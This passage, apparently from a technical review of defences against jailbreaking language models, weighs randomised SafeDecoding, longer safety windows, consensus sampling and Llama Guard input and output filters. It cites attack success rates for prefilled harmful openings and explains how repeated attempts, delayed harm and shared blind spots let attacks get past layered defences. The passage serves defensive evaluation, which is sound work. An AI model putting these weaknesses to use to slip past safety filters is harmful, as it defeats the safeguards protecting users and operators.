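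Randomness also gives a persistent user more chances. If an attack works under one in ten random settings, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way to evaluate randomised defences by averaging the attack's progress over many random draws. A test of randomised SafeDecoding would need to do the same, because noise could otherwise make the attack fail and the defence look stronger than it is.

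A longer window responds more directly to harm that appears late. Attack success levelled off at two tokens in the fixed-prompt experiments, but those prompts weren't designed to delay the harm, so they can't show how much a longer window would help. Any window that ends before the response leaves some text unprotected. A long window would also need a safety model like SSD's, which learned to stop after a harmful start.

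Independent models would reduce the risk of shared failures. A fine-tuned copy is about the least independent second model possible, and models from different developers may still share training data and weaknesses. With consensus sampling, models that are more independent may also overlap less in their distributions, so the method would abstain more often. An operator therefore wants models that agree on good answers but fail on different prompts, and nobody has shown how to train such a group.

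Adding filters is the most practical defense because an operator can do it now. An input filter can stop some requests before decoding begins. An output filter can detect harm anywhere in a finished response, but users wait longer because it must check the text before they see it.

Chawla and colleagues tested Llama Guard as both an input filter and an output filter. Refusal rates on AdvBench, HarmBench-Standard and the hard part of OR-Bench were almost identical either way. On a smaller set of 62 harmful requests with added context, the refusal rate was 100 percent with the output filter and 95.2 percent with the input filter. The paper doesn't report how often both filters missed the same request, which an operator would need to know before deciding to run both.

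SafeThinker shows why a filter needs a second defense. Its input classifier rated many requests with prefilled harmful openings as harmless or uncertain. The safety copy normally answers the requests rated harmless. Attacks with 20 prefilled tokens succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against the full system and 43.3 percent of the time when the safety copy was removed.

Extra layers can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues found that complicated defences often depended on only one or two important parts, and that some combinations were weaker than one of their own components. A filter adds most when it makes different mistakes from the safety model, so using the same model for both jobs loses much of that benefit. The operator also has to test the complete system with adaptive attacks, because separate tests of the filter and the rule can't show whether one prompt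 gets past both.
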